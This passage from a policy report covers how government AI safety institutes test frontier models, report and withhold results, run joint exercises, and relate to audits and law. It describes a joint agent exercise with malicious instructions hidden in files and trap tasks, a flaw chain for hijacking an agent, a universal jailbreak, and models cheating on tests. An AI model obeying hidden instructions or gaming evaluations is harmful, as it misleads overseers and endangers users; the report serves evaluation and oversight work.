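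Records of past runs are a safer source of evidence. After its first search missed an incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This suggests that such attacks were rare in Anthropic's records. However, the search relied on one of Anthropic's own models, and many transcripts came from runs in which the agent had no chance to reach an outside system.

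Offline testing is good enough for a government deciding whether to warn companies about a model that has already taken over Zero Energy. It is weaker evidence for telling them that a model is harmless, because a model that failed offline might have succeeded with internet access. To check this, testers could give the model better offline tools, then let it reach a few approved sites through a gateway that can block an action before it affects anyone. If they can't build such a gateway, they should report that the model failed offline and that they don't know what it could do with a connection.

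## Reporting the results and acting on them

Officials who hear that a model failed an offline test can judge the result only if they know which version the testers had, how hard they tried and what they left out. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a 2026 post from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the Canadian AI Safety Institute's advice on what to report. Most evaluators need to report much more. Reuel and colleagues found that the documentation of the median benchmark filled only 10.7% of the fields in their reporting system, although they don't expect anyone to fill them all.

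### What a report must contain

The Canadian institute asks evaluators to state at least the purpose of a test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. For tests of dangerous capabilities, that means covering the points below.

| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Purpose | A test that imitates ordinary users reveals little about attackers who reword a request hundreds of times |
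| Model version and settings | The developer may change the model before release |
| Access | Testers with three days and an ordinary account may have missed a lot |
| Elicitation | A low score after little effort is weak evidence of inability |
| Budget | A score that was still rising at the limit is a lower bound |
| Sample size | Ten runs of one task and one run of ten tasks support different conclusions |
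| Error | Without a confidence interval and the autograder's error rates, a small difference can look real |
| Known failures | Broken tools can lower a score, and cheating can raise it |
| Omissions | Readers can allow for a gap only if they know about it and the reason for it |
| Ties to the developer | A developer that pays for a test or can edit the report may influence it |

The Canadian institute illustrates statistical error with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. Readers can judge the gap more precisely if the report gives results for each question. The rival might have solved four questions that the first model missed and lost none, or gained 14 and lost ten. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 4–0 would occur by chance about one time in eight, and one at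 least as uneven as 14–10 more than half the time.

Most institutes lack the staff to run every test they would like, let alone document each one this fully. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice for them from INESIA, the French institute. Evaluators should first work out which decision the test will inform, who will make it, and which results would change what happens next. They should start with lightweight tests and go deeper only where those find something.

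This makes sense for an institute that has access to a model for one week, but an institute that stops after a quick test should report only that it found no sign of danger in, say, two days of work.

### What to withhold

The Canadian institute wants evaluators to publish as much as they can, but it makes exceptions for dangerous material, ways past a model's safeguards, and test questions that developers might train on. A set of questions and answers about nerve agents could help someone make a nerve agent, and anybody can copy a published jailbreak.

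Withholding questions also helps evaluators detect contamination. Suppose a tester randomly splits 400 questions in half and publishes one half. If a later model scores 80% on the public half and 65% on the private half, it has probably trained on the public questions or on similar ones. The Canadian institute thinks evaluators have to withhold a large share to reduce contamination substantially, since developers can generate new training questions from the ones they have seen. Evaluators still disagree about how large that share should be.

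In early 2024, AISI did not plan to disclose detailed results or methods, because of the risk of manipulation, according to techUK (2024). It has since released much of its software and published results for named models.

The main drawback of secrecy is that other testers can't repeat the work, so a badly marked question or a faulty tool may go unnoticed for years. But most of the gaps in published results aren't due to secrecy. The basic details that Reuel and colleagues looked for include the temperature setting and the maximum length of an answer, neither of which would help anyone build a weapon. An institute can publish these even if it keeps every question private. It can also explain how it wrote and checked the questions, and include a few harmless made-up examples.

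Another option is to let a trusted outsider repeat the secret test. The Federation of American Scientists proposes this for the classified US test of cyber abilities. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the models, and government agencies would still make the final decision. The centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on developers' fees. But they depend on the Department of Defense, which might make them slow to criticise its agencies.

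Institutes also sometimes leave out the names of models, although none of the Canadian institute's exceptions covers this. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long different developers' safeguards lasted but doesn't name the developers. Anonymity may make companies more willing to cooperate, but it also means customers can't choose the better-protected product and the company with weak safeguards faces little public pressure to improve them.

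### The 2025 joint exercise on agents

Even well-documented results are hard to compare if every institute tests differently. The Network has published three joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, one on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on agents in July 2025. Of the Network's ten members, only the United States did not take part in the third. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines each institute's role in the exercises, found no later one.

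Singapore led the first part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds of risky task. Some were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others had a malicious instruction hidden in a file the agent had to read. A third group were innocent requests with a trap, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which included a password. The tools were simulated, so mistakes could not hurt anyone.

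The institutes translated the tasks from English into eight languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Korean. Singapore ran two models on the tasks and had two other models judge the results. People at the institutes then marked the records in their own languages.

The UK led the second part, on hacking. The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. They began with the same settings and allowed ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each then changed different settings to see the effects. Staff from Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Korea and the EU AI Office read the transcripts. The figures below come from UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

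| Comparison | Result | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| English and other languages | English did slightly better overall, with about 40% of tasks handled safely, but not for every model or risk | Unclear, because there were few tasks |
| Human markers and model judges | They disagreed on about 23% of tasks for one judge and 28% for the other | The judges missed nuances and inconsistencies, and were usually too lenient |
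| Low and high temperature | One model's success rate fell as the temperature rose, and the other's hardly changed | The models respond differently to randomness |
| 2.5 million and 5 million tokens | Almost no extra successes | One model gave up early, and the other used the extra tokens badly |
| Working and faulty environments | The models met bugs on 13–40% of the tasks they failed | Faults in the simulated computers |

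UK AISI says the fraud and leakage set has about 1,500 tasks. The tasks that Seah and colleagues list come to 158 in English, and the rest are translations of them. A pass rate of 40% on 158 tasks has a 95% interval of about 33% to 48%, so small differences in pass rate between languages could easily be due to chance.

The pass rate also mixes safety with ability. On the innocent requests with a trap, an agent failed if it did something harmful, refused, or couldn't work the tools. The best pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, compared with up to 99% in an earlier exercise on conversations. UK AISI suggests that this drop may indicate greater safety problems with agents, but warns that the models and topics differed. Some of the drop may also come from agents that couldn't work the tools.

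The measured disagreement between people and model judges may be too low, because the human markers could see the judges' verdicts while they worked and may have moved their own marks closer to those verdicts.

The exercise was a limited check on whether institutes can reproduce each other's results. Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests itself, so that part mostly compared how people marked the same transcripts. The hacking part was a better check, because three institutes ran the tests from a common baseline. Its finding about token budgets is already dated, as AISI's 2026 studies of newer models found large gains above 2.5 million tokens. The advice to try several settings on a few tasks before a full test has held up better.

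### Where a finding goes

The Canadian institute recommends different levels of detail for different audiences. Developers may need everything, including the exact prompts, to fix a weakness. Other governments and trusted evaluators can receive sensitive results under controls. The public should get enough detail to understand the test without learning how to misuse the model.

AISI says it tells developers about worrying abilities and weak safeguards, and shares measures that have worked against a particular risk. The developer then decides what to fix and whether to release the model, though its own safety policy may limit that choice. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's first study of these policies, in 2024, found that each used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help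 develop a biological weapon. An outside test has more influence if the policy states in advance what result would count as crossing a threshold, and whether an outside result is enough to establish that.

Findings also reach ministers and security agencies, who can act without the developer's agreement. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a factsheet on the Trends Report, says AISI's results feed into work with national security partners and foreign governments. After agents attacked real targets during tests in 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre published a statement in which its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for real-time oversight and warned that detection after an incident would not be enough.

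Legislation may follow. In October 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, announced changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* also reports his plan to use frontier models to look for weaknesses in government systems. At internal events, officials had already found more than 400 software flaws this way and repaired them. A model's hacking ability is therefore useful to defenders too, if they learn about it early enough.

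### Cases in which a test changed something

The clearest public cases concern safeguards. In September 2025 AISI welcomed OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their work with it and CAISI. OpenAI described two flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could have taken control of the computer the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic described a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful requests, and said the discovery had led it to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that method.

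These accounts are good evidence because the companies admit the faults and say what they changed. But companies can publish the cases that make them look responsive and leave out the others. A published retest by the institute would show whether a repair worked.

Developers' own tests have affected releases more visibly. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) says that recent models had crossed thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which triggered stronger protections under the companies' own rules. For one of them, Claude Opus 4, Anthropic added the protections as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. An uncertain test result can therefore change a decision if the company has agreed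 to treat uncertainty as a reason for caution.

Other claims are vaguer. The government's factsheet says that AISI's work strengthens real safeguards and helps companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", but gives no example of either. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* quotes Narayan as saying that the government works with developers to find weaknesses and "fix them before they are widely used". The press release also cites the fortyfold increase in break-in time, but that figure doesn't show how much AISI contributed.

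Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. That count measures AISI's activity better than its effect, because some of the weaknesses may have been trivial, and the developers may have left others unrepaired or found them anyway. To show that a test made a difference, an institute would have to say what it found and when, what the developer changed, and whether the attack still worked afterwards. Ideally, it would also show that the developer's own team had looked for the weakness and missed it.

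In none of these accounts did a government institute's finding stop or delay a release. This may have happened in private, since the agreements between institutes and companies are mostly confidential. There is reasonable public evidence that the institutes have improved some safeguards, but much weaker evidence that they have influenced decisions about release.

### Whether testing without power lends approval

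This gap supports the main criticism of the institutes. A developer can announce that a government body tested its model, and customers may take this to mean that the model passed. The institute can't block the release to correct that impression. The company can also cite the tests when politicians propose binding rules.

AISI does not claim to approve models, and Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* notes that it neither approves nor bans them. But few customers will know this, and the company benefits when they assume AISI has approved its model.

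A better reply is that the companies would release their models anyway. Without the institutes, OpenAI might have left the flaws in ChatGPT Agent for someone else to find. This is a strong argument for testing, but not for keeping it voluntary, because the public could still be worse off if voluntary tests delay a law that would have made companies do more. It is hard to establish whether they cause such a delay, because nobody knows which laws Parliament or Congress would otherwise have passed.

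Some people think AISI is more useful without power over releases. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should become independent of its department but remain a technical body, not a regulator. A separate regulator could still hold that power, as the Commons business committee proposed.

The criticism is strongest when an institute tests a model and publishes nothing, as the American institute now does, because the company gets credit for cooperating and nobody outside can see whether the model did badly. An institute can best answer it by naming the model, listing the serious problems it found and saying which of them remained at launch. Even without new powers, an institute could insist in its agreements that a company may advertise a test only if the institute may publish a summary of the result. It should also disclose any right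 the company has to review what it publishes, as METR did in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Audits, laws and standards

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do much of this work and to examine the whole company, including how it protects its models from theft, uses them internally and decides what is safe. Many claims in a safety case are about these practices. For example, a developer may have promised that it will usually fix jailbreaks within a month. A tester with access to the model can find a jailbreak but can't check that promise, whereas an auditor with access to internal records and staff could.

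They propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as the starting point for all frontier AI. At the second, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors have more access to confidential information and rely less on what the company says. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. At the top level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

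Auditors have a conflict of interest if the companies they audit choose and pay them, because an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the next contract. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before staff move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body that supervises the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, much like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American companies' accounts. Without such a body, paid audits could repeat the problem of giving companies approval they haven't earned.

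American states are trying other tools, with an audit law in Illinois and a registry of auditors in California. A legal duty creates demand for audits, which voluntary schemes struggle to do, and a registry helps companies and officials find auditors. But a company can meet its legal duty with a poor audit, and a registered auditor may not be skilled, so both tools depend on standards for the audits themselves.

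The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, does more to define a good test. Besides external validity, it requires results that others can reproduce and internal validity, meaning that a result reflects what happened in the test and not a mistake in the method. In the 2025 joint exercise, bugs threatened internal validity and simulated tools threatened external validity. Companies that sign the Code must also use independent outside evaluators unless, for example, they cannot find a qualified one. The requirements are demanding but general, so regulators still have to decide how much evidence of validity is enough.

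AISI wants to work out more of that technical detail. In October 2026 it published its view of which practices frontier developers most urgently need and how it would develop them with industry. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the document as guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and test their models. AISI can update such guidance much faster than Parliament can change a law, which matters when a problem like cheating becomes common within a few months. But companies can ignore the guidance unless customers or regulators start to require it.

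Cavanaugh and Camilleri would use government purchasing to create that pressure. They want AISI to help set requirements for firms that check AI systems in sensitive areas such as critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which accredits the country's testing laboratories, would certify firms that met these requirements. AISI would also keep developing Inspect so that new firms could start more cheaply. The government estimates that the British assurance industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support, and it has set up an £11 million fund to encourage new technology.

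The plan would make checks available for far more systems than AISI could test itself, and would make AISI's work less dependent on early access to American models. But if every firm used Inspect, their tests might all share its faults, and agreement between their results would be weaker evidence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that ministers would have to widen AISI's mandate, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. A wider mandate would also give AISI an interest in the success of British assurance firms, much as CAISI has had an interest in the success of American developers. Leaving certification to the accreditation service would reduce that conflict of interest, although AISI would still have helped to write the requirements.
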